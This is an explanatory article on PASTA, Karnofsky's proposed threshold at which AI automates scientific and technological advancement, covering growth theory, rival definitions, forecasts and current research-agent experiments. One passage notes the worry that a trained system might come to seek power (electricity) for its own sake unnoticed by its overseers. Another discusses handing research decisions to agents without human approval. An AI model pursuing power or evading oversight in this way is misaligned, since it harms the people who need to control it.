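# Automating science and technology (PASTA) as a capability threshold

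## The idea of automating research, and where it came from

Holden Karnofsky coined the term PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, in 2021. It refers to a hypothetical level of artificial intelligence (AI) at which one system, or many together, could take over essentially what he called "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". He introduced the idea in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, on his blog, Cold Takes, while he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving.

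To meet the definition, a system must do much more than a clever research assistant does. Research and development, or R&D, is the work of finding things out and turning the findings into products and methods. Developing a new battery, for example, involves reading what others have tried, thinking of a promising material, working out how to make it, running tests, figuring out why a test failed, deciding whether to continue, and eventually designing a factory line that can produce the battery cheaply. Karnofsky means all of this work, and he includes manufacturing processes among his examples. A program that only did the reading, however well, would help chemists work faster, but it would not be PASTA. Karnofsky left it rather vague how close to "all" a system must come. In the roadmap to Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, the series to which the post belongs, he lists this as a weak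 point on which he could have done more.

### The shortage of minds

Karnofsky wanted the concept because he believed innovation is limited by the supply of people who can produce new ideas, which is small and grows slowly. He made the point earlier in the series, in *The Duplicator*, with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two identical people. One of his examples is Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 2020 for helping invent the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some copies of her could run the experiments she has no time for, and others could learn physics. The extra minds would speed up research even if nothing else about the laboratory changed.

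In economists' standard account, the size of an economy depends on its labour (people working), its capital (machines, buildings, energy sources and so on) and its total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from given amounts of labour and capital. If a bakery with the same bakers and ovens makes 5% more loaves because someone found a better way to schedule the baking, its total factor productivity has risen by 5%. New ideas raise total factor productivity, and R&D is the deliberate search for such ideas. People therefore contribute to output both as workers and as the source of ideas.

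For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Karnofsky illustrates this loop with food. Two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so there are now eight units, enough for eight people. Each of the eight then has a weaker idea, which raises the harvest by only half, but together their ideas take it from 8 units to 205.

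Historical growth figures roughly fit this account. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), cites estimates that world economic growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Then the acceleration stopped. From about 1880, people who grew richer had fewer children instead of more, a change demographers call the demographic transition, so extra output no longer produced extra thinkers. Income per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

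A curve that begins in 5000 BCE warrants caution, and Karnofsky acknowledges an open debate about whether past growth followed this pattern. But the case for PASTA requires only that more researchers produce more ideas, and that their number grow faster than new ideas get harder to find. Karnofsky puts the point about ideas getting harder to find in a footnote, though the case depends heavily on it.

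Karnofsky also argues that economic growth of 2% a year is temporary rather than the natural state of things. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that an economy growing at that rate for another 8,200 years would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth therefore has to level off at some point, collapse, or speed up and hit the limits sooner. The calculation alone gives no reason to expect a change this century. To argue for that, he needs something that could quickly increase the number of minds.

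### Putting machines in the loop

If AI systems could do research about as well as people, some of their ideas would be about batteries and drugs, and some would be about AI itself, such as a cheaper chip or a way of training that needs half the computation. The ideas about AI would lower the cost of running an AI researcher, so the same budget could run more of them, or better ones. This larger workforce would then have more ideas, including more ideas about AI. Davidson describes another route through the wider economy, in which new ideas raise output and the extra output pays for more AI systems. Either route would restore the link that the demographic transition broke, except that new ideas would lead to more AI systems instead of more children.

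AI systems would also increase in number much faster than human scientists. Raising a person and training them as a scientist takes decades, while copying a trained AI system requires a file transfer and a computer to run it on. Karnofsky adds that such systems could make temporary copies of themselves and run them at different speeds.

Karnofsky tested how much the link between output and population matters in a toy spreadsheet model, with duplicated people in place of AI. A hundred people make a hundred units of goods, every ten units are enough to create one more duplicate, and the hundred people have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. The numbers grow slowly at first, then become too large for the software to display. When he made the population grow exponentially regardless of output, the spreadsheet ran for about a thousand years without this problem. The two versions differ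 only in how the population grows, so the explosive growth in the first depends on output being used to create more people. Karnofsky made up the figures and included no limits on energy or materials, so the model is not a forecast.

Computers have helped with research for decades without setting any of this off. Karnofsky argued in 2021 that this was because the computers of the time could not do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently. In chip design, for example, a faster chip lets an engineer simulate the next chip sooner, but the engineer still has to decide what to simulate and interpret the result. Building more computers does not add engineers, so the supply of people limits how fast the loop can run.

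### How a machine might learn to do research

His sketch of how someone might build such a system starts by comparing two chess programs. Deep Blue, which IBM built in the 1990s, followed rules that people had written down, for instance that capturing a queen is worth nine points. AlphaZero, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, got good at chess by playing against itself. It relies on an artificial neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on the strengths of its many internal connections. These strengths start out random. After each game, the training procedure adjusts them slightly so that the network rates positions like the winner's more highly, and after a great many games it judges positions well. The trained network is a file of numbers, mostly unreadable even to its makers, that does the job whenever someone runs it. AI researchers call training by trial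 and error against a score "reinforcement learning".

Science, unlike chess, has no built-in score. Karnofsky imagines an AI playing a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", whose moves include downloading papers, adding notes to a file and writing instructions for experiments, while a panel of people rates how much it is helping. He calls this wildly impractical, understandably, since the panel would have to wait years to learn whether many of the ideas were any good.

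Karnofsky thought a piecemeal approach was more likely. Developers could train separate AIs to write papers, criticise blueprints or design manufacturing processes, using records of people doing these things well. They could also train AI judges. One might learn which papers were original from how later authors cited them, and developers could then use its verdicts to train another to judge originality from the text alone. Manager AIs could assign the work. Alternatively, developers could use enormous amounts of trial and error to train general abilities, such as learning from a textbook, and the system would then learn chemistry much as a student does.

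Since 2021, the systems that come closest to this picture have been agents. A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model that completes a task by taking many steps with tools, such as searching, running code, reading the result and trying again. The moves in Karnofsky's imaginary game describe quite well what an agent does.

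### A narrower target than general intelligence

Karnofsky said he was partly trying to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Five years earlier, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) had quoted Wikipedia's definition of AGI as a machine that can perform any intellectual task that a human being can. That definition demands a great deal, much of it irrelevant to the loop. An AI that could do the research would restart the loop even if it could not tell a joke or settle a custody dispute.

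It is not clear how much narrower PASTA is than AGI, and Karnofsky wrote only that it "might be" narrower. Research involves tasks such as noticing that an instrument reading looks wrong and persuading a sceptical colleague, and systems that could do all of this could probably do most office work too. The better reason for choosing PASTA is that it names the ability the argument relies on, so someone who thinks AGI is a confused idea can still ask whether machines could do the research.

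This is also why he let a collection of systems count. He expected many AI products, each earning its own revenue, to grow broader until some set of them could do everything in science and technology that used to need a person. He did not expect one laboratory to set out to build PASTA. The loop works the same whether one system or many do the work, although his colleague Ajeya Cotra has found a single system easier to reason about. But if collections count, nobody may notice when the threshold is crossed, because the parts could belong to different companies and a test of any one of them would not reveal that together they were enough.

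### Good's explosion and Open Philanthropy's definition

Older versions of the idea emphasize how clever the machines would be, while Karnofsky emphasizes how many there would be. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), includes Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that machines would soon outstrip human beings once they had started to think. The classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and this would lead to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of the argument, credits Good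 with its basic form.

Good described this machine as the last invention that people need ever make. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation there, but Graphcore, a chip company, includes his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's page of his quotations, but nobody did. His expectation that intelligent machines would need complex neural networks, which Graphcore also notes, was more accurate.

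PASTA only has to be about as good as human researchers and cheap to copy, whereas Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine far better than any human. Karnofsky allows that PASTA systems might edit their own minds and set off something like Good's explosion, but he thinks his argument doesn't depend on this, because a very large number of competent researchers would be enough.

The other source of the idea is Open Philanthropy's definition of "transformative AI", which Karnofsky explained in a 2016 essay as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His first example of what would probably qualify was AI able to perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. This is very nearly PASTA, except that it requires only one sufficiently important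 technology, while PASTA covers science and technology in general. By "unaided" he meant that the AI would be able to do the work alone, though he thought people and machines might well go faster together. His other examples included AI able to do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment, at about the cost of hiring people, and an AI-centred technology, such as autonomous weapons, that might itself drive the transition.

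Readers kept taking "transformative AI" to mean a smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Davidson reports that Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times its present rate. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in under three.

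PASTA is defined by what AI can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effects. Karnofsky claims that AI with this ability would have those effects. One can doubt that AI will gain the ability or that the effects would follow, which leaves three questions. The first is whether AI can automate research. In 2021, Karnofsky gave transformative AI about even odds of arriving by 2060, but it has since become possible to measure which parts of research machines can do and how reliably.

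The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the economic growth rate even without automated research. Automating R&D would speed up this change but may not produce it alone. If they are right, a world with PASTA could still need to automate production before growth rose dramatically.

The question of who should govern automated research covers the machines that do it, the people who own them, and what the research turns up. Karnofsky worried that people might know very little about how systems trained by trial and error worked inside. Such a system might score well whenever it gained control of more electricity and come to seek electricity for its own sake, and nobody might notice until it was quite powerful. Systems that did exactly what their owners wanted could still design bioweapons for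 them.

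## What would count as crossing the threshold

Karnofsky defined PASTA in one sentence, which was exact enough for most of his argument. But anyone judging whether a particular system has crossed the threshold, or predicting the year one will, has to decide what he meant by "essentially", "all of the human activities" and "needed to speed up". People who interpret these phrases differently can disagree about whether the same system is PASTA.

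### The wording of the definition

The word "essentially" allows for exceptions. Presumably a system should still qualify if the law requires a person to sign a form. But a task can take very little time and still hold up everything else. Suppose machines do all the work on a new drug except deciding whether the early results justify a trial in patients, and the few people who can decide have a year's backlog. Machines have done nearly all the work, measured in hours, but the drug still arrives a year late. So no percentage can replace "essentially" without a list of the tasks that remain.

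"All of the human activities" covers more than the word "scientist" suggests. Flanagan, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), points out that many scientific workers do monitoring and testing, and that almost three-quarters of research and development in OECD countries takes place in the private sector. A system that replaced every university physicist would leave most of this work unautomated. Much of the work is also physical, such as growing cells and repairing pumps.

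The word "needed," however, narrows the requirement. Scientists write grant applications and sit on hiring committees, but a workforce of machines might not need to do either. PASTA would have to automate only the activities that progress depends on, and nobody has a reliable list of those.

The vaguest part of Karnofsky's definition is "speed up", because he didn't say by how much. He also didn't say how much the system could cost to run. A system that could do everything a research chemist does, but cost a thousand times a chemist's salary, would arguably satisfy the definition and change very little, because nobody could afford to run many copies.

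### Doing the work and getting faster results

One can therefore read the definition as a claim about tasks or about results. AI crosses the threshold when research no longer needs people, on the first reading, or when science and technology advance much faster than they do now, on the second. Karnofsky argues that automating the tasks would bring the results, but either can happen alone. The overpriced chemist is a case of automation without acceleration. Conversely, if better software let the world's existing scientists finish their projects in a third of the time, progress might triple without any of them being replaced.

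Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* estimates the time between AGI and an AI that, given control of laboratories and factories, could advance technology by what would feel like a century in a single year. It puts a 25% chance on a gap of less than two years, 50% on less than ten and 75% on less than fifty. One argument it gives for a long gap is that technology may advance by tinkering, so that many people have to work at one level before anyone has the insights needed for the next.

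In a comment on Karnofsky's series, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objected that the definition could mean a marginal speed-up or one of several orders of magnitude, and that Karnofsky sometimes seemed to assume the larger one. Computers already do most of the calculation, illustration and simulation that scientists once did by hand. A scientist from the past might say that we have automated the vast majority of science, yet growth has not exploded. Vinding thought the rest could go the same way, with science moving from 90% to 99% automated over years at a familiar, fairly steady growth rate. He argued that even if full automation is bound to come eventually, it need not bring explosive growth.

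Karnofsky replied that he thinks some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than it has ever been. He granted that this is not self-evident and that he does not tightly prove it in his series. His reasons were the feedback loop, a projection of long-run economic growth without the limit on population, and the enormous potential of some technologies this research might produce.

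Vinding is right about the wording, and Karnofsky more or less concedes it. But the step from 90% to 99% is larger than it sounds. If people's share of the work behind each result falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the same number of people can support ten times as many results. Spread over thirty years, that is a gain of about 8% a year, and over five years it is nearly 60% a year. These figures generously assume that the machines' work costs almost nothing and that results get no harder to find. Still, for growth to stay at familiar rates, something has to offset the gain. With computers, new work for people offset part of it, because scientists who no longer did sums by hand found other things to do.

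Whether that can happen again depends partly on the pace of automation. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* cites an influential model in which the share of human tasks AI can do rises from 20% to 100% in four years. That would leave people little time to find new work that machines could not do. Vinding expects a much slower process, and the definition is compatible with both.

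Vinding had a similar complaint about "transformative AI". By his figures, the world economy almost tripled during the Industrial Revolution, between about 1760 and 1840, and grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. One could therefore argue that software has already helped bring about a comparable transition. Karnofsky accepted that the term was too vague to put to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, but thought most readers could see what he meant. Vinding asked why, then, anyone should try to forecast the year it would arrive. That is a fair question, and later forecasters have mostly dealt with it by choosing other milestones.

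### Neighbouring thresholds

The best known of these is AGI, which has no agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but a system could do most such work without doing any research. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, disputed the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5, a model then on sale, met this definition. The forecasting site Metaculus has a more detailed definition, partly about robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that a model could easily satisfy it and still be unable to help automate scientific research.

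The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from spring 2026, uses a stricter version. It requires a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This covers occupations that PASTA doesn't, such as law and accounting, but a system could qualify without being able to run a physical experiment.

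AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, defines two broader thresholds that would each include PASTA. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labour" when the same is true of every occupation.

Companies and forecasters close to AI development tend to use thresholds within AI research itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when there will be an "automated coder", roughly an AI that could take over all the programming at a leading AI company. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

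OpenAI's next goal, the "automated AI researcher", is harder to define. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised "a legitimate AI researcher" in an October 2025 livestream quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously, and Fortune (2026) described a system able to set its own research questions. In September 2026, OpenAI itself promised a researcher that "can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A system that chose its own questions and reported to a person could fit all three descriptions. But OpenAI could also announce success with a system that does much less than Fortune's readers would expect.

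| Threshold | What AI would have to do | Compared with PASTA |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Covers more kinds of office work, but no laboratory or factory work |
| High-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Includes PASTA and much else |
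| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Includes PASTA and much else |
| Automated coder | Do all the programming at a leading AI company | One activity within one field |
| Automated research intern | Complete well-defined research tasks under human direction | People choose the tasks and judge the results |
| Automated AI researcher | Advance AI research under human supervision | One field, with an unclear amount of supervision |

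### Hard cases

AlphaFold, a program from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. It does this very well, but on the task reading it is far from PASTA, because biologists still choose the protein, work out what its shape means for a disease and test the resulting drug. The results reading is less clear, because a hundred such tools, one for each hard step in biology, might make the field several times faster while people joined the steps together. Karnofsky would probably not count that, since the number of people would still limit the loop.

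A system that automated only AI research would not be PASTA, because it would cover just one science, but it might be the last step before PASTA. Cotra expects fully automated AI research to produce systems that learn new skills, including those for robotics, mining and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the rest of science and technology would then be mainly a matter of building enough machines. If she is right, the two thresholds are close together. Some AI companies already attach safety duties to the narrower one. However, her view depends on AI research being able to produce such fast learners. AI research is also an unusually easy science to automate, because most of its experiments run on computers.

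Machines that could do all of research would count as PASTA even if people still chose the goals, such as whether to cure malaria or build a fusion reactor, because PASTA concerns capability alone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the transfer of AI research to machines into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. It calls the handoff complete only when AI agents have the authority, as well as the capability, to do all three without people.

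Much depends on how detailed the goals are, though. Preferring a malaria cure to a reactor is a judgement about what people want, but deciding which of forty ideas about the malaria parasite to pursue next year is research. If machines are bad at that, the threshold has not been crossed. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at AI companies still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop, so by this standard the companies have not crossed the threshold even in their own field.

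The last case is an emulated scientist, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks as she does. Karnofsky calls these simulations digital people and treats them as a separate technology from PASTA, but one that would end the same shortage of minds. Emulated scientists would be enough for the loop, which needs only researchers that are quick to copy, though one could reasonably say that emulating a scientist adds a researcher rather than "automating" science.

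A more ambitious objection, drawing on the philosophers Karl Popper and David Deutsch, is that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can automate what they cannot predict. The second claim looks wrong, because AlphaZero's programmers automated chess-playing even though they could not have predicted the program's moves.

### How one might test for it

The usual test is the share of tasks that AI can do. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they expect AI to succeed 88–97% of the time on most text-based tasks by 2030.

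That may still fall short of near-complete automation, because the standard is "minimally sufficient quality" and research strings many tasks together. A project of twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, comes out right about 36% of the time if nobody catches the errors. Epoch AI, a research institute, similarly objects that one model matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic job tasks, while the economic impact of AI remained muted. A share of tasks also depends on who draws up the list, and Vinding's scientist from the past would have drawn up a different one.

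Another test is the number of human hours spent on each useful result, such as a new battery material that works. This number falls towards zero as people become unnecessary, and machines cannot lower it by producing work that nobody uses. The test is hard to apply because results differ in value, and one battery material may matter more than a hundred others. Companies publish figures that are easier to count. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August 2026, and 5.7 by November. These figures measure how much the agents run, and they can be high even if people are as necessary as ever. OpenAI also found that over half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, which is better evidence of whether people are still needed.

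The threshold can also be defined by the rate of progress, regardless of who does the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. When forecasters were asked to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. Even then, they thought progress was unlikely to triple in speed, so they evidently did not assume that AI that met a task-based threshold would also meet this one. A practical weakness of this test is that progress can also speed up because companies buy more computers or hire more people.

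Cotra, also writing in Planned Obsolescence, counts AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on the relevant benchmarks by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary. Farming, by comparison, would stop entirely without workers, because tractors need people to operate them.

She marks three milestones. At "adequacy", machines left alone make some progress, even if slowly. At "parity", losing the machines would slow progress more than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed progress up, as in chess, where a human partner can now only slow the computer down. Adequacy across all of science would satisfy the task reading, even if progress without people were very slow. The results reading requires machines alone to advance science several times faster than it advances today.

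This is the best test for PASTA because it would show directly whether people are still needed, but nobody can run it. Firing one company's technical staff would not be enough, since its executives would remain and its AI systems could still read everyone else's papers. A full test would require removing every researcher, technician and process engineer in the world. Cotra adds that the first crossing may go unnoticed even in AI research, because no company would hand its research over to machines that could barely do it.

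### How the date depends on the definition

Cotra writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. The same is true of forecasts that look much further ahead. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky (2021) gave odds for something enough like PASTA to count as transformative. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, gives dates for both of AI Impacts' thresholds.

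| Source | What it forecasts | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | AI enough like PASTA to be transformative | Over 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2023 survey | Machines can do every task better than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Every occupation is fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |
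| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of its panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median year 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, 2026 | AI research can continue without people | Adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, supremacy within another year |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028, a company target |

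The two rows from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart at the median, although an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks. Karnofsky noted the same inconsistency in a 2017 survey of 352 researchers, where the median was about 2061 for every task and about 2138 for every occupation. Respondents also expected AI research, which is itself a task, to take until about 2104. He concluded that they had not thought very hard about the questions, although their answers about tasks roughly matched his own odds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects of wording among the known limitations of expert surveys. According to AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports have quoted the task figures, which give the earlier date, far more often than the occupation figures.

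The Forecasting Research Institute's median year applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Combining it with the 80% chance that AGI does arrive by then gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Strictly speaking, the experts were forecasting what their fellow panellists will agree on. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for asking about other people's answers, though a commenter there notes that survey designers often do this to encourage honesty.

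There are also signs that the panel is too cautious. At the end of 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Shortly after the survey closed, a model reached that score by solving five of fifteen problems. That is a small sample, but the institute itself says its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

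The AI Futures Project relies on a measured trend in the length of programming tasks AI can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The forecaster must decide how long a task AI has to complete, with 80% reliability, to count as an automated coder. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, lowered his requirement from three years to one. If the length doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. The trend is about coding, so even an accurate forecast of the automated coder would not establish when machines will be able to choose research questions or run a laboratory.

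OpenAI's date is the nearest and the least like the others, since it is a company's target for its own product. Pistillo and colleagues say that frontier AI companies expect AI agents to be developing their successors, without human direction or approval, between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's March 2028 goal does not support that claim, because the automated researcher would still work under human supervision. OpenAI could therefore meet its target on time while both the complete handoff and PASTA were still some way off.

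## The steps of research that can be done at a computer

Some research happens entirely on a computer. Suppose a team wants to know whether a small language model learns arithmetic faster if its training starts with easy sums and moves on to hard ones. Somebody has to decide that the question is worth asking, find out whether anyone has already answered it, guess the answer, plan a fair comparison, write and run the code, interpret the numbers, look for mistakes, write a paper and decide whether to continue. Machines can now attempt all of these steps, but their success is much easier to judge on some steps than on others.

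| Step | What a machine must do | How one can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Find something unknown, answerable and worth knowing | Ask experts, or wait to see whether anyone uses the answer |
| Reading | Find the relevant earlier work and understand it | Look up the citations; a missing paper is harder to notice |
| Forming a hypothesis | Propose an answer that evidence could contradict | Test it |
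| Designing the experiment | Choose data and comparisons that would separate the hypothesis from its rivals | Ask experts |
| Execution | Write and run code that does what the design requires | Crashes are obvious; code that runs but does the wrong thing takes careful reading |
| Analysis | Draw only the conclusions that the numbers support | Rerun the analysis and compare it with the claims |
| Criticism | Find the flaws that matter and get them fixed | Plant errors, or compare the verdict with those of experts |
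| Writing | Report clearly and honestly what happened | Compare the text with the code and data |
| Deciding what to do next | Continue, change course or stop | Seldom possible, since nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out |

The order is only approximate, because the team may return to the design or even the question after a strange result. The checks also take different amounts of time. The arithmetic team will know within seconds if its code crashes, but may learn that its question was dull only after the paper has gone several years without citations.

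### Roles, judges and managers

The specialised roles and AI managers in Karnofsky's sketch of how PASTA might be trained now exist. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), GPT-6 acts as the principal investigator, Claude Opus 5 as the manager and Claude Fable 5 as the experimentalist. These are general-purpose commercial models that get their roles from written instructions, which is closer to Karnofsky's alternative of training general abilities first.

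Managers can also decide which projects to fund. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a large population of agents organised into laboratories. The laboratories submitted about 150 proposals, and a panel scored them and funded a few tens. No person intervened between the call for proposals and the first project reports. Nobody outside the project has yet reviewed the resulting papers.

Karnofsky proposed that AI judges could help train other AIs by judging papers for originality and errors. AI judges now exist as well, but they do a different job. In Lange, Grillotti and colleagues' *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), one agent writes a hypothesis, a plan and a list of criteria, but may not run experiments. A second agent runs the experiments and has to meet the criteria. When the paper is ready, an audit agent compares its claims with the data and sends it back if they don't match. Lange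 and colleagues use the criteria only to decide whether a piece of work passes, but they note that other developers have used such criteria to train models, as Karnofsky proposed.

The component that judges originality is the hardest part of the sketch to build, because it would have to learn from what later scientists found useful. Current systems mostly search for similar papers, which catches ideas that have already been published but doesn't filter out new ideas that aren't worth publishing.

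### The AI Scientist, stage by stage

The Agentic Scientist is the successor to The AI Scientist, a pipeline that turns a broad topic into a finished machine-learning paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Several of them work for Sakana AI, which helped design the system.

First, a language model writes short proposals, each with a problem, a method and expected results. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any proposal too similar to existing work.

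The system runs experiments in four stages. It first gets a simple version of the code to run, then adjusts the settings, then carries out the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. At each stage it tries many versions of the code in parallel. If a version crashes, or if a second model that inspects the graphs finds one with meaningless axes, the system marks that version as buggy and may try to repair it. It may also refine a version that works. At the end of a stage, a model picks the most promising version as the starting point for the next.

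The system then fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and graphs, and searches the literature again for papers to cite. The whole process takes several hours, and sometimes more than fifteen.

In the last stage, the Automated Reviewer, a language model writes five reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Yamada and colleagues tested it on human-written papers that ICLR, another leading conference, had accepted or rejected. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the accepted and the rejected papers, so guessing scores about 50%. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it scored 66%. The comparable human score, from an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, is also 66%.

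However, the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers make opposite mistakes. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. That leniency does more damage when most of the papers are bad. If only 5 in every 100 machine-written papers deserved acceptance, a reviewer with these error rates would accept about 4 of those 5 and about 49 of the other 95. Yamada and colleagues also use this reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer underlying models. The claim is plausible, but a reviewer this lenient might partly be rewarding more fluent prose.

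With the organisers' agreement, the team also submitted three AI-written manuscripts to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop and that the code worked, but had not edited anything. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which. One of the three, which reported a negative result, got scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. The team then withdrew it, as they had planned from the start.

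Yamada and colleagues call this the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a standard peer review. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the chance of it accepting at least one of three average human papers would have been about 97%. The team thought none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32%. The pipeline used models from 2025, and newer models would presumably do better. An early version of The Agentic Scientist has since helped produce a paper that a 2026 conference accepted, but people guided the work and edited the result.

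### Grading agents on real research questions

Conference review is a poor test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that in the NeurIPS experiments, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

In one experiment, called a shadow evaluation, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of one of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and more for computing. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

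The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The unaided engineering is still an advance, since *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that three of four attempts with older models failed during implementation or evaluation.

Most of the agents' mistakes were errors of judgement. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and concluded that the directions did not work. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They also asked other AI tools to review their drafts, and these raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol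 and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But these biases would not explain the tiny datasets or the unspent money.

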